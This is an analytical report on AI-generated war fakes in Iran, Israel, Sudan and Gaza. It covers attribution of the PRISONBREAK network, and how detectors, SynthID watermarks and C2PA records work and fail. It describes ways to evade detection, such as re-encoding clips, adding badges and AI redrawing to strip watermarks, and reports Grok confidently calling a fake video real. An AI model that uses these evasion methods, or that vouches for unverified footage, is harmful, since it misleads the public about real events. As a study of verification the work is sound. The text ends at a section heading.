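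Mohamed concludes that political loyalty influenced these judgements more than skill at detecting AI. The comments support this, but they are a narrow sample. People who write popular political comments probably hold stronger views than those who read silently, and "distrust" could refer to the recording or to the caption. Both recordings were audio, so the results may not apply to video. Mohamed had planned to include a post with authentic footage but reports no results for it, so the study has no baseline for how often these commenters distrust genuine footage.

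The most widespread denial in Sudan did involve video. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a story that Hemedti, the leader of the opposing paramilitary force, was dead and that his later appearances were fake. Some said he was an AI creation, while others suggested a twin or a humanoid robot. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of him from after his supposed death, 53 percent thought it was real, and the rest disbelieved it or weren't sure.

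### Old distrust and new doubt

There is a good deal of evidence that AI has mostly given people who were already distrustful a new excuse to reject real footage. In June 2025 some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths, until they saw the damage for themselves. Alimardani and Rigot trace this to decades of official lies. When a photograph of a corpse in the rubble of Tehran circulated that month, some people said it came from Syria, the kind of claim sceptics used to dismiss photographs before AI. A few weeks later Factnameh described people dismissing a genuine video of an explosion in a Tehran street as AI-generated and as government propaganda.

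Most of the people who rejected the Minab photograph opposed the Iranian government, and most of those who insisted that Netanyahu was dead did not admire him. In Sudan, commenters accepted or rejected claims that something was AI-generated depending on what they thought of the person making the claim. If AI were the main cause of disbelief, people would doubt welcome footage about as much as unwelcome footage, but in these cases they did not.

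But some people doubt real images without any obvious political motive. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. The accusers knew that image generators garble text, but not that cheap textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. Ismail spent hours insisting that he was real. Without AI, nobody would have doubted that because of misspelled embroidery.

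Alimardani's experience also suggests that ordinary uncertainty has grown. During the 2026 war, her team received an unprecedented number of requests for forensic analysis, and Iranian friends asked her to check what they were seeing online. People who had already decided what to believe would have had little reason to ask.

AI has also made accusations of fakery harder to disprove. If someone says that a photograph of Tehran really shows Syria, others can test the claim, because an earlier copy should exist. Someone who says that the photograph is AI-generated doesn't have to produce an original, so its defenders must prove that it is real, often with witnesses or satellite images that take days to obtain.

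Bayes' rule shows how the two explanations can work together. In the earlier example, a viewer who initially thought an event 1 percent likely would, after seeing convincing footage, think it 45 percent likely if fakes were rare but only 2 percent likely if they were common. So even if prior distrust determines which footage people reject, the prevalence of fakes can make that rejection much harder to overcome.

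The cases from Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Sudan are consistent with that combination, but they can't show how much AI adds, because nobody recorded how the same people responded to similar footage before fakes became common. Researchers could better estimate AI's effect by repeating the American experiments with genuine war footage and showing some participants a series of AI fakes first. If denials now work against video as well as text, and work best on the people who have just seen the fakes, that would suggest AI makes denials more persuasive as well as supplying an excuse for them.

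## Finding out who made a fake and who carried out an attack

When a video of a bombed building circulates in a war, people may need to know who bombed the building and, if the video is fake, who made it. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Israel acknowledged bombing Evin Prison in June 2025, but investigators took sixteen weeks to say who had probably made the fake video of the strike, and they still aren't certain.

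A guess about who made a fake can't settle who carried out an attack, or the reverse, but people are tempted to use it that way. After an explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, a screenshot circulated of a Facebook page on which the Israeli military seemed to claim responsibility. The page was fake, but one post showing it got more than a million views, according to Michigan Public's *Fake accounts, old videos and rumors fuel chaos around Gaza hospital explosion* (2023). The confession was believable because nobody had yet established what caused the explosion. The forgery was no evidence either way about the cause, since anyone could have made the page, including a stranger looking for views. Someone who learned that it was fake might still conclude that Hamas had forged it to hide its own guilt.

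### What each clue can show

Investigators often start by identifying the tool that made a clip. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a fake video from June 2025 in which Israeli protesters apologised to Iran. It carried the logo of Google's Veo and lasted eight seconds, the usual length of a Veo clip. Someone had cropped the logo out of another fake, which showed a missile strike on Tel Aviv, but other copies still had it. Such marks, like the hidden watermarks that some generators add, can prove that a clip is synthetic, but they narrow the search for its maker only to the people who use that tool. The company may be able to look up the account that generated the clip, but outsiders can't, and no company has a record if the forger ran the model on their own computer.

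Older forgeries often held more clues to their makers. Examiners could match a typed letter to one typewriter. They could also match a digital photograph to one camera, because each sensor leaves a faint pattern in every picture. A generated clip doesn't come from a camera, and much of its style comes from the model, so an intelligence officer and a teenager who type similar prompts will get similar results. The remaining clues mostly come from human choices, such as the Russian phrases in the deepfake of Rostyslav Shurma. These can suggest what language the scriptwriter speaks, but not who the scriptwriter works for.

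The first account to post a clip is a better lead, though its owner may not have deceived anyone. Four days before American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, a video appeared that its creator described as "Big explosion in a city | ai video". Someone else later claimed it showed the aftermath of the strikes. The earliest public copy may also have come from a private chat that investigators cannot see.

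If many accounts share creation dates, posting habits and text, they probably have one operator. These similarities can rule out a crowd of unconnected enthusiasts, but they don't show who the operator is. Email domains, login addresses and payment records can show that, but the platforms hold most of them. Motive is weaker evidence, since several governments, their supporters and people paid by the view may all gain from the same fake.

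Identifying who made a fake may not show which government was behind it, because states can hire contractors. Citizen Lab mentions two Israeli companies, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, that sold covert influence campaigns to clients around the world and advertised current or former ties to Israeli intelligence. Investigators who trace a network to such a company still have to find out which client paid for it. Sympathisers are even harder to connect to a government, because they may need neither money nor instructions.

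### The Evin Prison video

Citizen Lab used most of these clues to investigate PRISONBREAK, its name for the network that posted the Evin video. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University had found the first 37 accounts, and the investigators eventually identified more than 50.

Human Rights Watch established that Israeli strikes hit the prison between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time. At 11:52 an account in the network announced an explosion there, and at 12:05 another posted the fake video of a blast at the entrance. The first genuine video of the damage on X that Citizen Lab found appeared one minute later. From 12:36, accounts in the network told residents the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates.

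Unlike most viral war fakes, this one was therefore part of a campaign to get people to do something specific, but they don't seem to have done it. Most of the calls got almost no response, although one with a second, professionally edited video drew 46,000 views. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon. The first video did deceive several news organisations, which republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated.

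Citizen Lab had high confidence that a professional team ran the network. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but they published 99.5 percent of their posts after the start of 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on their phones. Posting times matched a regular working day. A group of unconnected Iranians would be very unlikely to share all these patterns.

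It was harder to tell who the team worked for. Citizen Lab compared three possible sponsors using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed at the CIA in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every explanation. Its full table, in Citizen Lab's published report, had ten rows:

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
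| Posts synchronised with the strikes | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| Professional use of AI | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising in Iran | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| Activity began the day before Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Middle Eastern working hours | Fits | Unclear | Fits some |
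| Similar campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Israel's foreign minister shared the video | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |

Citizen Lab said it could not attribute the network conclusively, but concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor working for one. It rated the likelihood of Israeli responsibility as "high", American responsibility as "medium-high" and another government's responsibility as low. These ratings are best read as a ranking, because "high" and "medium-high" can't both mean more likely than not if only one government was responsible.

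The ten out of ten for Israel is weaker evidence than it looks. The use of AI and Persian fits every hypothesis, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The first two rows are largely one observation, since Citizen Lab inferred the advance knowledge from the timing. The working hours would suit an office in Israel, but anyone posing as Iranians would also want to post during the Iranian day. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, shared the video an hour after it appeared, but he may have believed it was real, as several newsrooms did.

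The pro-Israel account is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It featured an AI-generated reporter and posted its own fake video of the prison on fire four minutes after the network's clip. Citizen Lab examined 83 accounts that had reshared one of the pro-Israel account's posts and judged that 70 of them sold engagement. All 70 had also promoted the PRISONBREAK network. One customer may have paid to promote both, or two customers may have used the same seller. Citizen Lab had medium confidence that the account and the network coordinated.

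The table has no column for a private group, such as an Iranian opposition organisation acting alone. Citizen Lab accepted that a professional team could conceivably have made the material quickly without advance notice, but thought this less likely. That judgement depends heavily on the timing. The fake video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a team with a photograph of the entrance and the kind of image-to-video tool Hany Farid suspected had been used could have finished well within that time.

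PRISONBREAK's behaviour throughout the war is better evidence of Israeli sponsorship than the Evin timing, which would not establish it alone. On 13 June, as Israel's first surprise attack began, the network posted at least nine images and videos of supposed explosions and unrest in Iran. A private group would have had to react very fast on several occasions. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also reported that an investigation by Israeli journalists had found similar Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian, which used AI and fake personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. Israeli sponsorship is still the best explanation for PRISONBREAK.

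### Whether the timing was new

Armies timed false stories to real attacks long before AI. The people behind the Gleiwitz raid and Garbo's messages about Normandy knew the military plan in advance.

Forgers can now produce convincing pictures of a particular attack while it is still going on, whether or not they have access to the plan. The SD needed a team of men and a body at Gleiwitz, while the Evin forger may have needed only a photograph and a few minutes. Eurovision News Spotlight says that journalists have usually had about half an hour after a major event to find genuine footage before misleading videos overwhelm it, and that this period is shrinking. At Evin, the fake appeared before the earliest genuine video that investigators could find.

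This speed also makes timing less useful for attribution. Pictures that appeared during an attack were good evidence against its planners when only they could have had pictures ready. Now that strangers can produce a clip within the hour, investigators need evidence that its maker knew something they could not have learned from the news. A post about the attack made before the first bomb fell would be close to proof of advance knowledge, but the earliest post Citizen Lab found in the network about an explosion at Evin came 35 minutes after the first strike.

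### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike and later reported 471 deaths. American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300. Within hours, Israel said that Islamic Jihad, another Palestinian armed group, had fired a rocket that fell short.

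Many news organisations had already reported the ministry's version. The *New York Times* first ran the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say", then changed it twice, replacing "strike" with "blast" in the final version. Its editors later admitted that the early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas.

By then, the Palestinian leader, Mahmoud Abbas, had withdrawn from a planned meeting with President Biden, and Jordan had called off the summit that included it. Biden, who was just leaving Washington, visited only Israel, VOA reported. Protests broke out across the Middle East, and Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the African Union blamed Israel. Biden endorsed the misfired-rocket explanation the day after the summit was cancelled. Six days after the explosion, Pompilio and Wittes (2023), in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*,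 found that almost none of the governments and organisations that had reacted early had revised their statements.

None of this required AI. The most influential claim came from a government ministry, and ten days of Israeli bombing had made it easy to believe. People also presented old footage as new, and someone posing as an Al Jazeera journalist claimed to have seen evidence of a Hamas rocket. Israel posted a video as evidence on its official X account, then removed it after a journalist noticed that its timestamp was well after the explosion.

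Even careful analysts misread genuine footage. An Israeli spokesman and several news organisations pointed to an Al Jazeera broadcast in which a projectile broke apart above Gaza's skyline shortly before the hospital explosion. The Associated Press relied heavily on this footage in its first analysis, on 21 October. Hours later an investigator pointed to video from Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, which showed that the projectile had come from Israel and exploded too far from the hospital to have caused the blast. Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* dropped the footage but kept the conclusion that a Palestinian rocket had probably gone astray. CNN did the same in *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast*, by Xiong, Melwani and colleagues. Pompilio and Wittes had cited both organisations' earlier work while criticising others for failing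 to correct themselves.

In November, Human Rights Watch (2023) published an analysis of the physical evidence. The crater was about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, far too small for the large bombs Israel was dropping on Gaza. The sound before the explosion, the fireball and the marks left by fragments were consistent with a rocket of the kind Palestinian groups often use. Human Rights Watch called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely", but its researchers could not visit the site, identify the munition or determine who had fired it.

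Fragments of the weapon would probably settle the question. A witness told Human Rights Watch that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had collected all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show it to the world, while another said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Large parts of a munition usually survive an explosion, and Hamas had a strong reason to display pieces of an Israeli bomb if it had them. Its failure to do so is fairly good evidence against an Israeli strike, though fighting in the area might have delayed an investigation.

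The most detailed objection is *Israeli Disinformation*, by the London research group Forensic Architecture. It tracked 17 Palestinian rockets launched shortly before the explosion and concluded that all had burned up their fuel about four kilometres from the hospital. An Israeli spokesman had claimed that a rocket's leftover fuel caused the fire, but if this conclusion is right, none of the 17 could have caused it that way. The cameras may have missed a rocket, however, since the Associated Press counted "at least 17". Human Rights Watch also noted that the fire could have spread to fuel in the parked cars. Forensic Architecture considers the cause unresolved and doesn't identify an Israeli weapon that would explain the damage.

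A misfired Palestinian rocket is still the best-supported explanation, but it is not proven. Human Rights Watch suggested that a UN commission of inquiry could investigate. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Treatment of detainees and hostages and attacks on medical facilities and personnel* (2024) examined attacks on four other Gaza hospitals instead.

Generated video would have made the investigation harder. Analysts corrected the Al Jazeera error by comparing the footage with a second camera's, which worked because both recordings were genuine. If someone had released a convincing fake that seemed to be filmed from a third position, analysts would have had to work out which recordings to trust before they could trace any rocket. They would also have had reason to ask who made the fake, although they might have learned nothing about the explosion from the answer.

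### Fakes that frame the enemy

A deceiver can also make a fake in order to blame the enemy for it, a false-flag operation that works best if people expose the fake. For example, an army accused of bombing a school could secretly release a crude generated video of the attack and then accuse the other side of forging it. People might then dismiss genuine footage of the school too. The army would not need to make the fake if the enemy or its supporters had already supplied one, as Iran's embassy did after the strike on the school in Minab.

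No one seems to have proved a wartime case of this kind involving synthetic video, but hackers have framed others by planting clues. In 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Traces in the malware pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the traces were forged. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

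Investigators therefore need to ask how hard each clue would be to plant. A forger can easily add a foreign phrase, use a particular generator or post during another country's working hours. Maintaining dozens of accounts for months takes far more effort. Iran could have made one clumsy video of Evin to discredit Israel, but it is hard to believe it would run a whole network urging Iranians to overthrow their government for that purpose. Citizen Lab excluded Iran because it was the network's obvious target.

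Because false flags are possible, people caught spreading a fake can also blame the enemy for it, as Iranian state television did over the F-35 jets. Such an accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove, so it deserves little weight unless the accuser can show how the enemy put the fake into circulation.

### How long attribution takes

Days after the Evin strike, Linvill told CBS News it was not clear who was behind the fake videos of the prison. Citizen Lab published its attribution on 14 October 2025, 113 days after the strike and 112 days after the war ended.

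This is quicker than in the older cases, where the delay ranged from 15 months for Nayirah's identity to almost nine years for the KGB's part in the AIDS campaign. But those cases ended with a confession or a confirmed identity, while Citizen Lab could name only the most likely sponsor. The Evin case fits the prediction that investigators will usually identify a fake's maker too late to affect its immediate use. The findings on Al-Ahli also came after the decisions that depended on them. The summit collapsed within hours, and Human Rights Watch took 40 days to publish.

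Lack of access to records caused part of the delay in the Evin case. Citizen Lab could see only the first letter of the email domain that many of the accounts shared, while X could see the full addresses and probably where the operators had logged in. Citizen Lab sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September and had received no reply when it published its report two weeks later.

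## Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

Investigators have to establish that a clip is fake before they can ask who faked it. A detector estimates from the pixels whether AI generated or altered the clip. A watermark reader searches the clip for a hidden signal that some generators add. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that records where the file came from. None of these can establish whether the event in the clip happened, although people often treat the results as if they did.

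### How a detector works

Developers train a detector on many videos or images labelled as real or generated. Training adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two groups. Gazis and colleagues describe the traces it can learn, including flaws within a frame, inconsistencies between frames and unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. The detector then scores each new clip, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a clip as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips.

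A detector can also rely on incidental patterns in its training data, such as clip length. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called Skyra on clips from one generator. It caught 34 percent of them when their lengths varied, but 96 percent when they all lasted about five seconds. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds was associated with whether a clip was real or generated. When the researchers gave Skyra the same frames with numbers in place of timestamps, most of its advantage on five-second clips disappeared, because it had been relying partly on the timestamps.

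### Why a flag can be wrong so often

A detector can sound very accurate and still be wrong about many of the clips it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 percent of the disputed clips in a war are AI-made, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones. Out of 1,000 clips, it flags 72 of the 80 AI-made ones and 46 of the 920 real ones, so only about 61 percent of the flagged clips are AI-made.

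By Bayes' rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90 divided by 5), which turns prior odds of 8 to 92 into 144 to 92. The answer depends heavily on how common fakes are:

| Share of disputed clips that are AI-made | Share of flagged clips that are AI-made |
|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 8% | 61% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% |

Nobody knows the true share for any recent war, and counting the Community Notes that mention AI doesn't reveal it.

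Running a clip through several detectors helps only if people report all the results. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of real clips, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 23 percent of real clips.

### Tests on crisis footage

Liang and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced about 16,000 fakes that began with the same setting and lighting as the real footage.

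Seven detectors from earlier research did about as well as guessing on these clips. In older tests, they had scored a fake higher than a real clip 68 to 99 percent of the time. On the new clips, their average for each generator was 44 to 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real clips, they caught only 3 to 8 percent of the fakes on average. If 8 percent of clips were AI-made, a flag from a detector that caught 7 percent of them at that false-alarm rate would raise the probability of a fake only to about 11 percent.

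Twenty human reviewers did better. They correctly identified generated clips 60 percent of the time, but they also mistook real clips for generated ones 23 percent of the time.

Sharing a fake video makes it harder to detect. Liang and colleagues simulated sharing by re-encoding clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding a news-style badge. Skyra and a similar detector, tested in five configurations, caught an average of 46 percent of fakes before these changes and 1.4 percent after. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips lowered the average from 30 to 14 percent.

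These tests did not use fakes that had circulated in a war, and they did not cover the commercial detectors that newsrooms use, which may do better. Error rates for clips that did circulate are scarce, because someone must first establish by other means which clips are real.

The Russian flag videos are the nearest thing to a field test of detectors. Commercial software flagged some of them with high confidence, including scenes from Pyskunivka, a village that General Gerasimov claimed on 27 August. But Bern found that the suspect clips were increasingly passing the software's pixel-level checks. One likely reason is that most of each frame is genuine drone footage. In *New York Times* tests, detectors also performed poorly on images mixing real and generated parts, according to DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*.

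### How a watermark works

Google adds a watermark called SynthID to the images its AI tools generate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two neural networks. After a model generates an image, an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for viewers to see. A decoder can later examine a copy, without the original, and output a score for whether the watermark is present.

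The developers train the networks to avoid missed marks and false alarms, while limiting how much the encoder changes the picture. During training they crop, compress, rotate and recolour the pictures so that the mark survives such edits.

To interpret a score, the software compares it with the scores of n pictures known to have no mark:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

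The software reports a watermark if an unmarked picture would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of scoring as high as the one being tested. A similar comparison with marked pictures can rule a watermark out. If both comparisons are inconclusive, the software can abstain.

Google tested a version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs, and the system detected 99.98 percent of the watermarks after ordinary edits, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At those rates, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, compared with 18 for the detector in the example.

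A negative result is far less informative, because many generators don't add this mark. Suppose a quarter of the 80 AI-made clips in the example came from generators that do. The check would find those 20 and wrongly flag about one real clip, so a positive result would be right about 95 percent of the time. But 60 fakes would remain among the other 979 clips, so not finding a mark would lower the probability that a clip is fake only from 8 to 6 percent.

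A forger can also try to remove a watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture. Adding a watermark to a genuine photograph may be more dangerous in war because it makes real evidence look artificial. An army could do this without breaking the watermark, by using a Google tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of its own crimes and then circulating the marked copy.

Some companies' checks have worked less well than Google's test suggests. In July 2026 Meta previewed a tool for detecting AI images. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), a Reuters report, said the tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026) put the share missed at more than half.

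Google's tool has had the opposite problem. In October, Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Some of them might not have known about an earlier edit, but Google then updated the tool, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault.

### How a provenance record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance records. Its *Content Credentials* gives the example of a camera that supports the standard. When someone takes a photograph, the camera writes statements about the device and the image and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It lists the statements and the hash in a claim, signs the claim with a secret key and embeds the whole record in the file.

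To check the record, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also verifies the signature and checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list. A trusted timestamp can show that the certificate was valid when the camera signed. If someone edits the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one.

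A valid provenance record shows who or what signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a generated video. C2PA deliberately leaves people to judge whether the scene was real. People also have to trust the signer to be persuaded by the signature. A signed video of Netanyahu would have done little to convince people who thought his government was hiding his death.

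Provenance records are also easy to lose. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva simulated the circulation of AI-generated images, audio and video, and measured how often software could still recognise four kinds of mark. They set the false alarm rate at 0.1 percent and did not test SynthID.

| Mark | Untouched file | After compression, cropping or re-encoding | After AI tools tried to remove the mark |
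|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Signature watermark | 97.8% | 64.3% | 12.7% |
| Tree Ring watermark | 97.3% | 71.8% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian Shading watermark | 99.3% | 86.2% | 24.3% |

A screen recording removes the record too, since it creates a new file. One remedy is to store a copy of the record in a database and put a watermark in the image that points to that copy, but this works only if the watermark survives.

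A missing provenance record is weak evidence that a video is fake, because using the standard is voluntary and someone filming an air strike under a hostile government may have good reason not to attach details about their device.

### What SynthID showed about the radar site

In March 2026, the *Tehran Times* posted a fake satellite image of the American naval base in Bahrain as the second of a pair that supposedly showed a radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The post drew over 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's tool found a SynthID watermark showing that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the second image. AAP also noticed buildings in that image that were missing from the first.

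Genuine satellite images showed that the base had suffered damage, including to the white dome shown in the fake. The watermark was good evidence that the picture was artificial, but not that the dome was intact or that the attack had failed.

A photograph from the same war appears to show an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot has only four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID mark in the image. But a video of the scene suggests that the encounter was real and that someone had used AI to enhance a picture of it, according to Dawn's *AI enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*.

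### Fake satellite images

Investigators often check a video against satellite images, so a fake satellite image can make a false video seem confirmed. In the earlier Bayes example, a satellite image showing damage raised a viewer's belief in a strike from 18 to 91 percent, because such an image appeared after only 2 percent of false rumours. If fakes became common enough that one appeared after 30 percent of false rumours, the image would raise that belief only to 40 percent.

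Viewers struggle to spot these fakes. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification in Greece, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice". Forgers can also impersonate real companies to seem credible. An account on X posed as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, and posted a picture of smoke plumes over a Qatari refinery. The plumes were nearly identical because someone had copied them.

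The war also made genuine images harder to get. Satellite companies restricted access to keep armies from using their pictures for targeting. Planet Labs, a large commercial operator, delayed its high-resolution images of the Middle East by two weeks, according to Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*. Some images still came out sooner. Journalists used pictures taken on 2 March by another company, Vantor, to identify damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and a Saudi refinery, EBU reports.

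These delays affect the public much more than they affect a government with its own satellites. A journalist who must wait two weeks can't correct a fake in time to influence a decision due tomorrow, whereas a commander may be able to get a new picture within hours.

Investigators can avoid most fake satellite images by getting the picture directly from the company that took it. Pictures from other reputable suppliers are less certain to be authentic. In March the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI, according to DW.

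### Using detectors to deny real footage

People who want to deny real footage can use a detector's false positives as evidence that it is fake. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips would flag 46 of the 920 real clips in the earlier example. Someone can share a screenshot of one of those results without mentioning the error rate or any other detectors that disagreed.

Netanyahu posted a video from a café to show he was alive. The video was authentic, but NewsGuard found an X user citing a result from the commercial detector Hive as evidence that it was fake.

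Some people present what looks like forensic analysis. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reproduces a purported heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that a tool supposedly found suspicious. Most viewers can't tell whether a real detector produced the colours, or what they would mean if it had. Brookings notes that even some open-source investigators used supposed detection results to deny that authentic images from the war were real.

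The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the denials of the Minab photograph left the strike's victims having to prove that their deaths and grief were real. A false detector result makes that harder, because relatives then have to rebut something that looks scientific.

Detectors can also make a fake more believable. In the simulated sharing test, they increasingly classified generated clips as real, so a forger could post a degraded copy along with a detector result that classified it as real.

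### Checking the event itself

Open-source investigators use older methods to check whether a clip shows what it is said to show. After the strike at Minab, journalists located the school by matching satellite images with two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings whose signs were in Farsi. Witnesses' videos confirmed the area.

Once investigators know the place and date of a video, they can estimate the time of day from the direction and length of the shadows. This is a good way to catch old footage with a new caption.

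Geolocation is little help against a fake built on real footage, as the Russian flag videos showed, but shadows can still reveal what the forger added. Bern found inconsistent shadows near some of the soldiers and flags.

Footage from several cameras is harder to fake because the positions and timing have to match from every angle. Footage from a second camera revealed the mistake about the Al Jazeera footage after the Al-Ahli explosion. As generators improve, though, a forger may be able to produce several matching views, so it will matter more whether the recordings came from unconnected people.

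Witnesses can answer questions about what happened outside the frame and may still have the original file. They can also lie, as Nayirah did in 1990, and finding them can take days or put them in danger. But a forger with a convincing clip still has to find people who will support it when questioned separately.

The best investigations combine these methods. For *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, Full Fact compared the picture with satellite views of several bases and found no matching layout, then searched legitimate reports and did not find the picture. A SynthID watermark confirmed that Google AI had been used. Full Fact also reported that a real drone attack had killed six American service personnel elsewhere in Kuwait, so that readers would not take the debunking as a denial of that attack.

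### What to say when the evidence runs out

Investigators sometimes can't reach a conclusion, and calling a file "real" or "fake" would then mislead people. A good verdict separately addresses whether AI made or altered the file, whether the file shows the claimed place and time, and whether the event happened. It also lists the copy examined and each test's result and error rate.

For example, a verdict on a clip of a burning refinery might read: "The buildings match the refinery. We found no watermark, but many generators don't add one. Our only copy is too compressed for a detector to be reliable. We have no second recording or recent satellite image, so we can't confirm the fire. A satellite image due on Thursday could show whether the refinery burned."

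This is more useful than "no evidence of AI", which readers may take to mean the clip is real. It also shows them when to check again.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a verdict of "defer" for commanders considering a military response whenever the probability that footage is authentic falls below the required threshold. They suggest a threshold of 70 percent for reversible responses without physical force, well below their thresholds for a strike. If the verdict includes even a rough probability, a family near the refinery can use it to decide to leave while a commander waits for the satellite image.

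## Chatbots as wartime fact-checkers

Few people who see a clip of a burning refinery will check its shadows or wait for a satellite image, but anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot whether the clip is real. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, and get a public reply. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message they sent it over the next six months, according to Indicator.

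### What a chatbot can see and find

A general chatbot receives the user's question, usually with the text of the post, and some products also pass it pictures or still frames from a video. The chatbot can describe objects in the images, read signs, and search the web or recent posts for reports of the same event. It then writes an answer that fits this material. Hany Farid told NPR, in *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), that chatbots are good at recognising things such as the building styles and cars typical of a place. But OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT can't judge whether a camera recorded the scene.

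The wording of the question can also change the answer. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. When users asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but in Arabic it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. He recommends asking a chatbot to describe what is visible or read any text, because asking "Is this real?" leads it to guess.

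Accurate news reports can mislead a chatbot that is checking a video. After missiles hit a city, the chatbot can quickly find true reports of the attack and may treat them as confirmation that a clip of it is real. But those reports would exist whether someone had filmed the clip or generated it, so they provide almost no evidence either way. In June 2025, Grok vouched for an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, basing its answers on real coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN.

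### The fake airport video

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, as the 12-day war began. An AI classifier identified nearly 130,000 posts related to the conflict, and almost half of them dealt with misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv drew over 6.8 million views. Users tagged the chatbot Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the replies described the damage as real and located it at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 percent described it as real but located it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies cited on-screen text such as "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

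The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing the note a minute later and did so 67 times to say that the video was inauthentic. Its answers became more accurate, although some still called the footage real. The video hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the volunteers who wrote and rated the note. The 67 replies all relied on that note, so together they were one piece of evidence.

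### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

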